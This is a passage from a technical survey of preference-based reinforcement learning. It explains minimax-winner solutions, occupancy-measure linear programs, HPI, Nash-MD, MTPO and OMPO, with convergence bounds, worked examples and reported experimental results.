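Against a robot that always walks, the running robot gains $1$ in two thirds of comparisons and loses $1$ in the rest, so its margin is $+\tfrac13$. A policy solves the contest if its margin is at least zero against every policy with well-defined long-run shares, including history-dependent policies.

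This criterion ignores anything that happens only at the start, however long the start lasts. It also ignores order, so two policies tie if they spend the same share of time on every pair, even if one does all its running in long bursts and the other spreads it out.

### Tasks that forget where they started

To be useful, these long-run shares should not depend on where the robot starts, and the unichain condition ensures that they don't. It requires that, under any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, the robot ends up moving within the same set of states wherever it starts. The robot may pass through other states first and never return to them. The robot that can stay put in either of two rooms, which had no finite mixing time, also violates this condition.

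HPI also needs the task to be aperiodic, which means that no such policy visits states in a fixed cycle. If every run drained the battery, a robot that always ran would alternate between ready and charging. It would spend half its time in each state, but the probability of it being ready at a given step would keep alternating between zero and one. The 50% chance of staying ready after a run prevents this cycle.

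Even-Dar and colleagues required every step to shrink the influence of the starting state, but here that influence only has to fade eventually. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that adding a small probability of returning to the start from every state satisfies both of their conditions, though it changes the task.

### Why the present state is enough

The margin between two policies depends only on their occupancy measures, so a history-dependent policy can do better than a stationary one only if it reaches an occupancy measure that the stationary one cannot. (A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever it is in a given state.) Every occupancy measure must satisfy a balance equation, since in the long run the robot enters each state as often as it leaves it:

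$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

In a unichain task the converse is also true, by a result that Colaço Carr and colleagues take from Martin Puterman's textbook on decision processes. Any distribution $x$ that satisfies the balance equations is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')},$$

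with arbitrary choices in states where the denominator is zero. For each history-dependent policy with long-run shares there is therefore a stationary policy with the same shares, and the two have the same margin against every opponent.

The balance equations are linear, so the set of occupancy measures is closed and convex. The minimax argument for a symmetric game then applies to this set, so the value of the game is zero and some occupancy measure guarantees it. Every finite unichain contest therefore has a stationary solution, and we can find one by solving the game among stationary policies alone.

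That solution may have to randomise, unlike the best policy for a reward. In the robot's task, "always run" beats "always walk" by $\tfrac13$, "always walk" beats "always creep" by $1$, and "always creep" beats "always run" by $1$. The rule for three-way cycles gives these policies weights of $\tfrac37$, $\tfrac37$ and $\tfrac17$. When their occupancy measures are averaged with these weights, the robot runs $\tfrac27$ of the time, walks $\tfrac37$, creeps $\tfrac17$ and charges $\tfrac17$. It is ready $\tfrac67$ of the time, so when ready, the stationary solution runs with probability $\tfrac13$, walks with probability $\tfrac12$ and creeps with probability $\tfrac16$.

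SPO's two-junction task had no such solution, because its oracle judged the two turns together and the state did not record the first one.

### An exact solution by linear programming

The standard linear program for a zero-sum game has one row for each deterministic policy, so with $S$ states and $n$ actions it has $n^S$ rows. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid listing the policies by using the balance equations to describe the set of all occupancy measures.

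Suppose we fix our own occupancy measure $x$ and look for the opponent that does best against it. This is an ordinary average-reward problem, and its linear program has a dual with one number $h(s)$ for each state and one number $\kappa$ for the margin we can guarantee. Maximising the dual over $x$ as well gives the complete program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \;& \kappa \\
\text{subject to } \;& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,M((s,a),(s',a')) + \sum_{s''} P(s''\mid s',a')\,h(s'') - h(s') \;\ge\; \kappa \quad \text{for all } s',a', \\
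& x \ge 0, \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \quad x \text{ satisfies the balance equations.}
\end{aligned}
$$

To show that $\kappa$ is a guarantee against any opponent, we multiply each inequality in the second line by $x'(s',a')$, where $x'$ is the opponent's occupancy measure, and add them up. The terms with $h$ cancel because $x'$ satisfies the balance equations, which leaves our margin against the opponent on the left and $\kappa$ on the right. By duality, the program finds the best possible guarantee, which is zero by symmetry.

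In the robot's task, we can set $h$ to $0$ when the opponent is ready and $\tfrac67$ when it is charging. The stationary solution has a margin of $-\tfrac37$ against a moment of running, which favors the opponent, but running leads to the charger half the time, where the solution gains $\tfrac67$. The terms in the inequality for running therefore sum to $-\tfrac37 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67 = 0$.

The program has $Sn + S + 1$ variables and $2Sn + S + 1$ constraints. With ten states and four actions, that is 51 variables and 91 constraints, compared with 1,048,576 deterministic policies. The usual program for an average-reward decision process has only $S+1$ fewer variables and $Sn$ fewer constraints. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so solving the contest is in P, like the simpler problem with a reward.

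Colaço Carr and colleagues call this surprising, and say that nobody had yet published complexity results for reinforcement learning with pairwise preferences. But Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) had published a closely related result in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*. They studied the same kind of preferences over final outcomes in decision trees, where each situation can be reached by only one path. They solved the randomised problem with a linear program of polynomial size, and proved that finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard. Randomising makes the problem easier because mixtures fill the gaps between deterministic plans, which makes the set of options convex. The newer theorem extends the polynomial result to endless tasks in which the same states recur.

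### Earlier methods based on best responses

Even a program of polynomial size can be too large. With 10,000 states and ten actions there are 100,000 state-action pairs and $10^{10}$ entries in the table of margins, so an iterative method may be the only practical choice.

The earliest such methods come from decision theory, where a margin extended to random outcomes by averaging is called skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) credits Peter Fishburn with introducing it in 1982 and working out exactly which preferences it can represent. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) applied it to finite-horizon decision processes. Its double-oracle algorithm keeps a list of policies, then repeatedly solves the game among them and adds a best response to the solution, until no response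 improves on it. The algorithm requires known transitions, and the list can become very long.

A year later, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues replaced the list with a record of how often past episodes ended in each final state (*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*). The reward for reaching a final state is its average margin against this record. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values from experience, learns a best response to the reward while the record changes more slowly. They proved that the record converges to the outcomes of a minimax winner. This is a form of fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of all past play. Averaging avoids the endless cycling that comes from responding only to the latest policy.

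One of their tests was a car race. The oracle preferred finishing to crashing out, and a faster finish to a slower one. The new method crashed out in 41% of races. They compared it with three ordinary Q-learning agents, each of which paid a penalty for crashing out and a cost for time:

| Penalty for crashing out | New method wins | New method loses | Crash rate of the Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
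| 10 | 37% | 36% | 48% |
| 25 | 48% | 34% | 31% |
| 40 | 54% | 34% | 26% |

A penalty of 10 worked about as well as learning directly from the comparisons, but the designer would have had to find that number by trial and error.

Gilbert and colleagues compared only final states, which limited their method to tasks with episodes. They left endless tasks for future work, and their proof gives no rate of convergence. HPI handles endless tasks and has a convergence rate, but its theorem assumes exact calculations with known transitions, while Q-learning works from experience alone.

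### One round of HPI

HPI starts with equal action probabilities in every state and repeats three steps. It first computes the occupancy measure $x_t$ of the current policy $\pi_t$ and adds it to a running average. It then finds the average margin of each state-action pair against the current policy:

$$c_t(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} x_t(s',a')\,M((s,a),(s',a')).$$

This payoff plays the role of a reward, and a Q-value adds up the expected payoffs over the endless future:

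$$Q_t(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[c_t(s_k,a_k) \mid s_0=s,\, a_0=a\big].$$

With ordinary rewards, Even-Dar and colleagues had to subtract the policy's long-run average from every term. Here that average is already zero, because a policy has margin zero against itself. In an aperiodic task, the expected payoff approaches zero quickly enough for the sum to converge. The third step is a Hedge update in every state:

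$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}.$$

In the first round the robot runs, walks and creeps with probability one third each, and spends $\tfrac27$ of its time on each gait and $\tfrac17$ charging. With a learning rate of 1, the update gives:

| Action | Payoff $c_1$ | Q-value | Probability in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | $+0.143$ | $-0.163$ | $0.246$ |
| Walk | $+0.143$ | $+0.265$ | $0.377$ |
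| Creep | $+0.143$ | $+0.265$ | $0.377$ |
| Charge | $-0.857$ | $-0.735$ | $1$ |

The three gaits have the same immediate payoff because each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Only the Q-values account for the downside of charging, so the robot runs less often.

The size of a single Hedge learner over whole policies would be a drawback, and Colaço Carr and colleagues also see no obvious way to estimate the learner's probabilities when a neural network represents the policy.

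### Returning one policy from many

Since Hedge's last iterate need not converge, HPI returns a policy built from the average occupancy measure $\bar x$:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\bar x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \bar x(s,a')}.$$

This weights each iterate by the time it spends in the state. Suppose one iterate spends $0.9$ of its time in state $s$ and always plays $a$ there, while another spends $0.1$ of its time in $s$ and always plays $b$. Then $\bar x(s,a) = 0.45$ and $\bar x(s,b) = 0.05$, so the returned policy plays $a$ with probability $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$. Averaging the action probabilities would make that probability $0.5$, and the resulting policy would generally have a different occupancy measure.

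The averaged measure $\bar x$ satisfies the balance equations because each iterate's measure does, so by the result for unichain tasks it is the occupancy measure of $\hat\pi$. The average policy, which draws one iterate and follows it forever, spends the same expected share of time on each pair as $\hat\pi$, so the two policies have the same margin against every opponent. They can still behave quite differently. If half the iterates always walk and half always creep, the average policy picks one gait and keeps it, while $\hat\pi$ keeps switching between them.

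For SPO, the corresponding weight is the probability that an iterate's own choices lead to a history. HPI needs only one running total per state-action pair because each oracle query covers only a single moment.

### The guarantee

After $T \ge \log n$ rounds with a suitable learning rate, the optimality gap of the returned policy is at most

$$4 M_{\max}\,\tau\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{T}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour.

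The proof by Colaço Carr and colleagues starts with a version of the performance difference lemma for endless tasks. Let $V_t(s)$ be the average of $Q_t(s,\cdot)$ under $\pi_t$. An action's Q-value is its payoff plus the expected value of the next state:

$$c_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) - \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_t(s').$$

The margin of any stationary opponent $\pi$ against $\pi_t$ is the average of $c_t$ over the opponent's occupancy measure. In that average, the balance equations let us replace the value of the next state with the value of the present one, so

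$$\bar M(\pi,\pi_t) = \sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)\,\big[Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big].$$

As in soft policy iteration, the weights belong to the opponent and stay fixed between rounds. Let $d(s) = \sum_a x^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time the opponent spends in $s$. Summing over rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \bar M(\pi,\pi_t) \;\le\; \sum_s d(s)\,\text{Regret}_s(T) \;\le\; \max_s \text{Regret}_s(T),$$

since the shares sum to one. The left-hand side equals $T$ times the opponent's margin against $\hat\pi$, because the margin is linear in the occupancy measure of each policy. The optimality gap is therefore at most the largest average regret of any local learner. This also covers history-dependent opponents, since each has a stationary counterpart with the same shares.

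It remains to bound the Q-values. No payoff exceeds $M_{\max}$ in size. As the next section of the argument shows, state values are at most $M_{\max}\tau$ in size, and $\tau$ is at least 1, so Q-values are at most $2M_{\max}\tau$. For payoffs of that size, the short proof for Hedge gives

$$\text{Regret}_s(T) \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{\eta} + \eta\,T\,(2M_{\max}\tau)^2.$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\log n/T}\,/\,(2M_{\max}\tau)$ and dividing by $T$ gives the stated bound. It has the same form as SPO's bound on the optimality gap, with $\tau$ in place of the horizon.

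Suppose the margin is a probability minus one half, so $M_{\max} = \tfrac12$, and take $\tau = 10$ and four actions. Reaching a gap of $0.1$, which means that no opponent wins more than 60% of comparisons, then takes about 55,000 rounds. A tighter analysis reduces this to about 8,400 rounds, with a correspondingly larger learning rate. It bounds the size of the Q-values by $M_{\max}(1+\tau)$, which is $5.5$ instead of $10$ in this example, and uses Hoeffding's lemma to improve the constant, as for SPO.

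### How long policies take to settle

When a policy starts in a given state, its probability of being in each state at each step can differ from the long-run share of time it spends there. Summing these differences over all steps gives the total extra or missing time in each state. The constant $\tau$ must be at least the sum of the absolute values of these totals, for every starting state and every stationary policy.

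A state's value is the sum of the expected future payoffs from that state. Payoffs average to zero when states are weighted by their long-run shares of time, so only time spent above or below those shares contributes to the sum. The value is at most $M_{\max}\tau$ in absolute value.

For the household robot, $\tau$ is 2. A robot that always walks but starts on the charger spends one more step charging and one fewer step ready. Colaço Carr and colleagues note that $\tau$ may grow with the number of states, which does not otherwise appear in the bound. The growth can be exponential, because $\tau$ has to cover bad policies as well as good ones.

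In a corridor of ten rooms, the robot tries to move left or right each step but goes the opposite way 10% of the time. If it runs into an end wall, it stays where it is. The task is unichain and aperiodic, but under a policy that tries to move left in the five left-hand rooms and right in the others, the robot rarely crosses the middle, so the half it started in affects its position for a very long time. This policy alone forces $\tau$ above 46,000, and each additional pair of rooms multiplies that figure by about nine. With two actions and $M_{\max} = \tfrac12$, the theorem requires about 590 billion rounds for a gap of $0.1$, while the exact linear program for the same corridor has 31 variables.

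HPI may do much better than this, since it may never produce such a bad policy. Returning to the start with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step also helps. Each step then multiplies the influence of the starting state by at most $1-\varepsilon$, so $\tau$ is at most $2/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the corridor needs about 11 million rounds. But the robot then restarts every hundred steps on average, and the best policy for this modified task may not be the best for the original.

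The recommended learning rate also depends on $\tau$, which is hard to calculate. The existence proof shows that the total extra and missing time has a maximum, because it varies continuously with the action probabilities, but does not give the size of that maximum. A learner such as AdaHedge, which adjusts to the range of payoffs it receives, would not need to know $\tau$ in advance.

### Preferences about more than one moment

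HPI suits preferences about what is happening now, such as a robot's speed, posture or distance from an obstacle. It suits the diner's preference for exactly one running leg only if the state includes the count of running legs described for SPO.

When the oracle's answer depends on the whole trajectory, the state has to contain the whole history. In SPO's two-junction task, restarted after every second turn, the state must therefore record the first turn. The second turn then completes a route, so the margin between two second turns can be the oracle's answer for the two routes, with all other margins zero. Half of the robot's steps are second turns, so a quarter of the comparisons involve two complete routes, and the average margin is a quarter of the margin between routes. For episodes of $H$ steps the factor is $1/H^2$, so the theorem as stated requires $H^4$ times as many rounds to reach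 the same gap between trajectories, even if $\tau$ does not change.

The restarted task is also periodic, since the robot reaches the first junction on every second step. HPI's Q-values would converge only if the robot waited a random number of steps between episodes. Colaço Carr's master's thesis develops a discounted version of the contest that does not need long-run averages and can represent tasks with a finite horizon. This version still compares single state-action pairs, so a preference about whole trajectories would again require a state for every relevant history.

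## Multi-turn dialogue: learners held close to a reference policy

SPO and HPI return an average of their iterates because the last iterate of Hedge can drift away from the minimax winner. For a large language model, storing every iterate to compute this average takes too much memory. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) avoids the average by changing the game so that it penalizes each policy for departing from a fixed reference model, as in INPO. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from single replies to whole conversations with an algorithm called Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO).

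### The penalised game

Let $\mu$ be the reference policy and $\alpha > 0$ the strength of the penalty. For a single reply, the penalised payoff of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$ is

$$P_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu).$$

Here $P$ is a win probability, so a tie is worth $\tfrac12$. A penalty of $\alpha$ on this scale equals $2\alpha$ on the scale of margins in $[-1,1]$. Each policy's penalty is added to its opponent's payoff, so the two payoffs still sum to one and the value of the game is still $\tfrac12$.

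The penalised game has only one solution. Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both solve it. Each guarantees at least $\tfrac12$, so they tie with each other, and $\tfrac12$ is the most that any policy can get against $\pi_2$. Both $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ therefore maximise the payoff against $\pi_2$. The KL penalty makes that payoff strictly concave, so it has only one maximiser, and $\pi_1 = \pi_2$.

The solution $\pi^*_\alpha$ satisfies

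$$\pi^*_\alpha(y) \;\propto\; \mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*_\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

It gives positive probability to exactly the replies that the reference can give. With a uniform reference, the three-option matrix has these solutions:

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Solution ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Optimality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306, 0.370, 0.324 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 0.343, 0.465, 0.192 | 0.055 |
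| 0.01 | 0.409, 0.424, 0.167 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 | 0 |

The uniform reference has a gap of $0.200$, so with a penalty of 1 the solution is no harder to beat than the policy it started from.

Munos and colleagues also had practical reasons for the penalty. A learned preference model is most accurate on replies like those in its training data, and a developer may want to keep the new policy close to a model already known to be safe.

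### Nash learning from human feedback

A Hedge learner in the penalised game uses the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \mu(y)^{\alpha\eta}\, \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary Hedge. Otherwise, each round moves the log-probabilities a fraction $\alpha\eta$ of the way back to the reference before adding the new payoffs. Suppose there are two possible replies with equal payoffs, and the reference gives one of them probability $0.8$ while the current policy gives it $0.5$. A round with $\alpha\eta = 0.1$ then raises the current policy's probability for that reply to $0.535$.

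This pull is enough to stop the widening loops on the three-option matrix. A learning rate of 2 on win probabilities equals the rate of 1 on margins in the earlier run of Hedge. Adding a penalty of $0.1$ gives:

| Round | Hedge iterate | Gap | Penalised iterate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.486, 0.492, 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.400, 0.444, 0.155 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.155, 0.183, 0.663 | 0.601 | 0.336, 0.487, 0.177 | 0.043 |
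| 30 | 0.202, 0.798, 0.001 | 0.318 | 0.335, 0.470, 0.196 | 0.062 |
| Limit | none | | 0.343, 0.465, 0.192 | 0.055 |

The penalised iterates spiral inwards and pass close to the original minimax winner on the way, so the gap at round 10 is smaller than the gap in the limit.

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, makes one further change. The opponent is no longer the current policy but a geometric mixture of it with the reference, proportional to $\mu^{\alpha\eta}\pi_t^{1-\alpha\eta}$. They proved that each round then satisfies

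$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\alpha\eta_t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2 .$$

With a learning rate of $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$, the last iterate after $T$ rounds is within a KL divergence of $8/(\alpha^2(T+1))$ of the solution. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound falls to $0.01$ after about 80,000 rounds. It does not depend on the number of replies or on how unlikely they are under the reference policy.

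Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version on summarising Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. They kept the weight on the reference in the opponent's mixture fixed within each run and varied it between runs. With no weight on the reference, which is pure self-play, the trained model won 48.9% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary RLHF. With a weight of $0.125$, it won 59.8% and also beat every other model in the comparison. A model trained only to beat the reference won 14.8% against the RLHF model. They did not tune each method's settings separately, and they warn against using the results to rank the methods.

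They also give an example where a game may suit a divided population better than a reward. Three groups of raters, each about a third of the population, have preferences that together form a cycle over three replies. If one group shrinks slightly, the reply with the highest Bradley-Terry reward changes, and a policy that maximises the reward switches to it completely. The minimax winner still gives each reply a probability near one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the group sizes.

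### MTPO: one comparison per conversation

In MTPO, a policy takes $H$ turns in a conversation with a user, and the state before each turn is the conversation so far. The oracle compares only finished conversations that began from the same prompt. A single turn can be hard to judge by itself. For example, when a chatbot asks a question instead of answering, a rater can't tell whether that helped until they see how the user responds and what the chatbot does next.

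Colaço Carr and colleagues list MTPO among the methods with no guarantee that stationary policies do as well as history-dependent ones. The missing guarantee matters little for dialogue, because the state already contains the history.

The penalty for a conversation is the KL divergence between the distributions over whole conversations that the policy and the reference produce. The user's replies follow the same probabilities under both and cancel, so the divergence is a sum over turns:

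$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_h) \,\|\, \mu(\cdot \mid x_h)\big)\Big],$$

where $x_h$ is the conversation before turn $h$. The Q-value of giving reply $y$ at that point is the expected final result minus the penalties still to come:

$$Q_t(x_h, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi_t) - \alpha \sum_{k=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(\cdot \mid x_k) \,\|\, \mu(\cdot \mid x_k)\big) \,\Big|\, x_h, y\Big].$$

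The rival conversation starts from the prompt, not from $x_h$. A policy must hold up against conversations that took a different course from the first turn, so comparing only continuations of the same conversation would not be enough. Each state then has its own local learner:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x_h) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid x_h)^{\alpha\eta_t}\, \pi_t(y \mid x_h)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\, e^{\eta_t Q_t(x_h, y)}.$$

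The proof tracks how far the solution is from the current policy. In each state, the local update multiplies this divergence by $1-\alpha\eta_t$, then adds a term of order $\eta_t^2$ and $\eta_t$ times the current policy's local advantage over the solution. Shani and colleagues weight these local inequalities by how often the solution visits each state. As in SPO, these weights stay fixed between rounds. A version of the performance difference lemma then adds up the local advantages to

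$$P_\alpha(\pi_t \succ \pi_t) - P_\alpha(\pi^*_\alpha \succ \pi_t),$$

which is never positive, because the current policy ties with itself and the solution at least ties with everything. With $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$, the last iterate satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{32H}{t+1}\,\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha^2},\; H^2 \log^2 \frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big\},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability that the reference gives to any reply. This is the version in the appendix of Shani and colleagues. The theorem in their main text has a looser constant when the second term is the larger.

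The dependence on $\mu_{\min}$ makes the bound very weak for language models. Suppose a conversation has ten turns and the least likely reply consists of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound falls below 1 only after nearly seven billion rounds.

Shani and colleagues proved a similar result for a variant, MTPO-$\tau$, which compares the policy's conversations with those of the opponent used in Nash-MD, a mixture of the policy and the reference policy.

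### Teaching students and selling cars

The version for language models trains a second network to estimate values, then updates the policy with gradient steps on the estimated advantages. It keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy but drops the term that holds each new policy close to the previous one. Shani and colleagues argue that the reference policy already provides enough stability.

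The three-option matrix shows why the dropped term can matter. Without it, an exact update would jump to $\mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi_t)/\alpha}$, renormalised. This rule converges for a penalty of 1, but for a penalty of $0.1$ it ends up switching between nearly pure $b$, $a$ and $c$. Small gradient steps may prevent these jumps in practice, but the theorem does not cover such steps. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also says that, to its authors' knowledge, exponentially fast convergence under general preferences requires a term tying each update to the previous policy.

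For their main test, Shani and colleagues created a task called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The student may prefer discussion, lectures or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know which. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, and the researchers trained smaller T5 models on them to play both roles. Gemini Ultra then judged pairs of conversations between these smaller models on clarity, enthusiasm and the student's participation, and the researchers trained further T5 models to predict its judgements. A prompted Flan-T5 XL model judged 1,600 new conversations per comparison:

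| Method | Feedback in training | Wins against the fine-tuned starting model | Wins against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Single turns | 83.6% | 39.9% |
| Nash-MD | Single turns | 65.3% | 32.8% |
| RLHF | Whole conversations | 78.8% | |
| MTPO | Whole conversations | 90.9% | 56.7% |
| MTPO-$\tau$ | Whole conversations | 90.7% | 58.8% |

Nash-MD did badly with feedback on single turns. Shani and colleagues suggest that this feedback was inaccurate and that it moved Nash-MD further from the starting model than it moved RLHF. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF head-to-head but won less often against the starting model than single-turn RLHF did, so no single score per method can reproduce all the win rates in the table.

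The advantage was larger when Gemini Ultra was the judge. MTPO-$\tau$ beat multi-turn RLHF in 71% of comparisons between models with 770 million parameters and in 86% between models with three billion. This test was closer to the game the models had trained on, because Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences. No human judged the conversations.

A second test, Car Dealer, had an ordinary reward based on the sale price. The preferences came from a Bradley-Terry model of that reward, which should favour methods that learn a reward:

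| Source of feedback | Reward method | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Model learned from comparisons | 53.2 | 58.6 |

With the exact oracle, MTPO did slightly worse than a method with access to the rewards, by more than the reported confidence intervals of $0.2$ to $0.3$, although Shani and colleagues conclude that it learns equally well. MTPO clearly did better than the reward-based method when both learned from the same comparisons. They suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model because it depends less on which policy produced the data. Oddly, MTPO also got higher rewards with the learned preference model than with the exact oracle.

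### OMPO: a comparison after every turn

In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) instead ask the oracle to compare two conversations after every turn. A policy's payoff is the sum of its win probabilities over the $H$ turns, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Comparing after every turn shows more directly which turns were good or bad. The method also applies to mathematical reasoning, where each step of a solution counts as a turn.

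Suppose one conversation is ahead of another after each of the first nine turns but behind after the tenth. MTPO's oracle compares only the final results, so it prefers the other one. The new payoff gives the early leader nine points out of ten. Wu, Viano and colleagues want early turns to count because they think people usually master simpler, earlier tasks first.

Their basic algorithm, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), puts a Hedge learner at every state. It needs at most

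$$\frac{16 H^4 \log(1/\mu_{\min})}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds for a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the summed win probabilities. The fourth power arises partly because the payoff can now be as large as $H$. For a fixed gap per turn, $\varepsilon$ also grows with $H$, and the number of rounds grows as $H^2$, as it does for SPO.

The optimistic version, OMPO, works with occupancy measures as HPI does. Here $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy reaches conversation $s$ at turn $h$ and gives reply $a$, for a fixed opening prompt. The two conversations develop independently after the prompt, so the expected payoff is

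$$\sum_{h=1}^H \sum_{s,a,s',a'} d_h(s,a)\, P\big((s,a) \succ (s',a')\big)\, d'_h(s',a').$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of $d$ and $d'$ when the other is fixed. The cancellation that speeds up optimistic Hedge for one decision therefore applies here too, since payoffs can change only as much as the opponent's occupancy measure changes. Q-values at separate states lack this property because they also depend on the policy in later turns.

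Let $r_t(s,a)$ be the average win probability of $(s,a)$ against the current policy at the same turn. OMPO chooses

$$d_{t+1} = \arg\max_{d}\;\Big[\beta\,\big\langle d,\, 2r_t - r_{t-1}\big\rangle - D(d, d_t)\Big]$$

from the occupancy measures that the transitions allow. The angle brackets denote the total payoff when $d$ weights each term, $\beta$ is the learning rate, and $D$ is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence. As in SPO, one learner is enough. At the end, OMPO converts the average occupancy measure into a single policy, as HPI does.

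The theorem guarantees a gap of $\varepsilon$ after

$$T = \frac{10 H \log(1/d_{\min})}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

rounds, where $d_{\min}$ is a positive lower bound on the reference's occupancy measure. It assumes a fixed number of turns, exact preferences and exact updates, which require the user's reply probabilities. The learning rate must be at most a constant that depends on $D$, about $0.71$ for the KL divergence.

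The formula contains $H$ only once, but $d_{\min}$ usually shrinks as conversations get longer. If each turn has four possible replies, the reference is uniform and the user's replies are predictable, then $d_{\min}$ is $4^{-H}$ and its logarithm adds another factor of $H$. For ten turns and a gap of $0.1$ per turn, OMPO needs about 2,000 rounds and MPO about 222,000.

A test with exact calculations agreed with the faster rate. On ten random gridworlds with up to 100 states, OMPO reached a very low gap after 100 updates, while MPO took 2,000. The tests on language models were further from the theory. Wu, Viano and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds with the preference model PairRM as the oracle, and GPT-4o mini scored the resulting conversations from 1 to 10 on a benchmark called MT-bench-101:

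| Method | Best average score over three rounds |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.22 |
| Iterated DPO | 6.36 |
| Step-DPO, which compares individual steps | 6.55 |
| SPPO | 6.58 |
| MPO | 6.74 |
| OMPO | 6.78 |

To save computation, MPO and OMPO replaced the Q-value with the preference at the current turn alone. The experiment therefore shows that feedback on every turn helped, but it does not test planning over later turns. A separate run of MPO that used the rest of the conversation did slightly better in the first two rounds and about the same in the third.

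The gains on mathematics were small. OMPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 85.6% to 87.8% on the school-level problems of GSM8K, and from 55.4% to 57.9% on the harder problems of MATH. Step-DPO, which used GPT-4 to locate the first wrong step in each solution, reached 86.8% and 58.4%. OMPO needed only a smaller model to compare solutions.

### How far the penalty moves the solution

MTPO's theorem applies to the last iterate in the penalised game. OMPO's theorem applies to the original game, but to an average rather than the last iterate, even though OMPO's language-model experiments keep the last model. The reference policy affects only training time in OMPO, but in MTPO it also affects which policy training converges to.

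The definition of the penalised game gives a simple limit on this effect. The solution $\pi^*_\alpha$ at least ties with every opponent $\pi$, so

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*_\alpha) \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, an opponent whose divergence from the reference is 1 can win at most 60% of comparisons. At a divergence of 5 or more, the bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Policies that resemble the reference therefore cannot beat the solution by much, but a very different policy may beat it easily.

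Shani and colleagues show that the solution must also stay close to the reference. Its divergence over a whole conversation is at most $1/(2\alpha)$, because a larger divergence would incur a penalty greater than anything the solution could gain by winning. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit is 5, so the solution cannot consist entirely of a kind of conversation that the reference produces less than once in 148 tries ($e^5 \approx 148$), however strongly the oracle prefers it.

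A weaker penalty reduces these effects but slows convergence. For a single decision with a uniform reference over $n$ options, the solution of the penalized game has an optimality gap of at most $2\alpha \log n$ in the original game. Stopping Nash-MD after $T$ rounds adds at most $4/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ to the gap, by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the total bound is about $5.7\sqrt{\log n}\,/\,T^{1/4}$. Guaranteeing a gap of $0.1$ with three options therefore takes about 12 million rounds, compared with about 440 for the average policy of ordinary Hedge. Both figures come from upper bounds, and the last iterate of Nash-MD may do much better than its bound.

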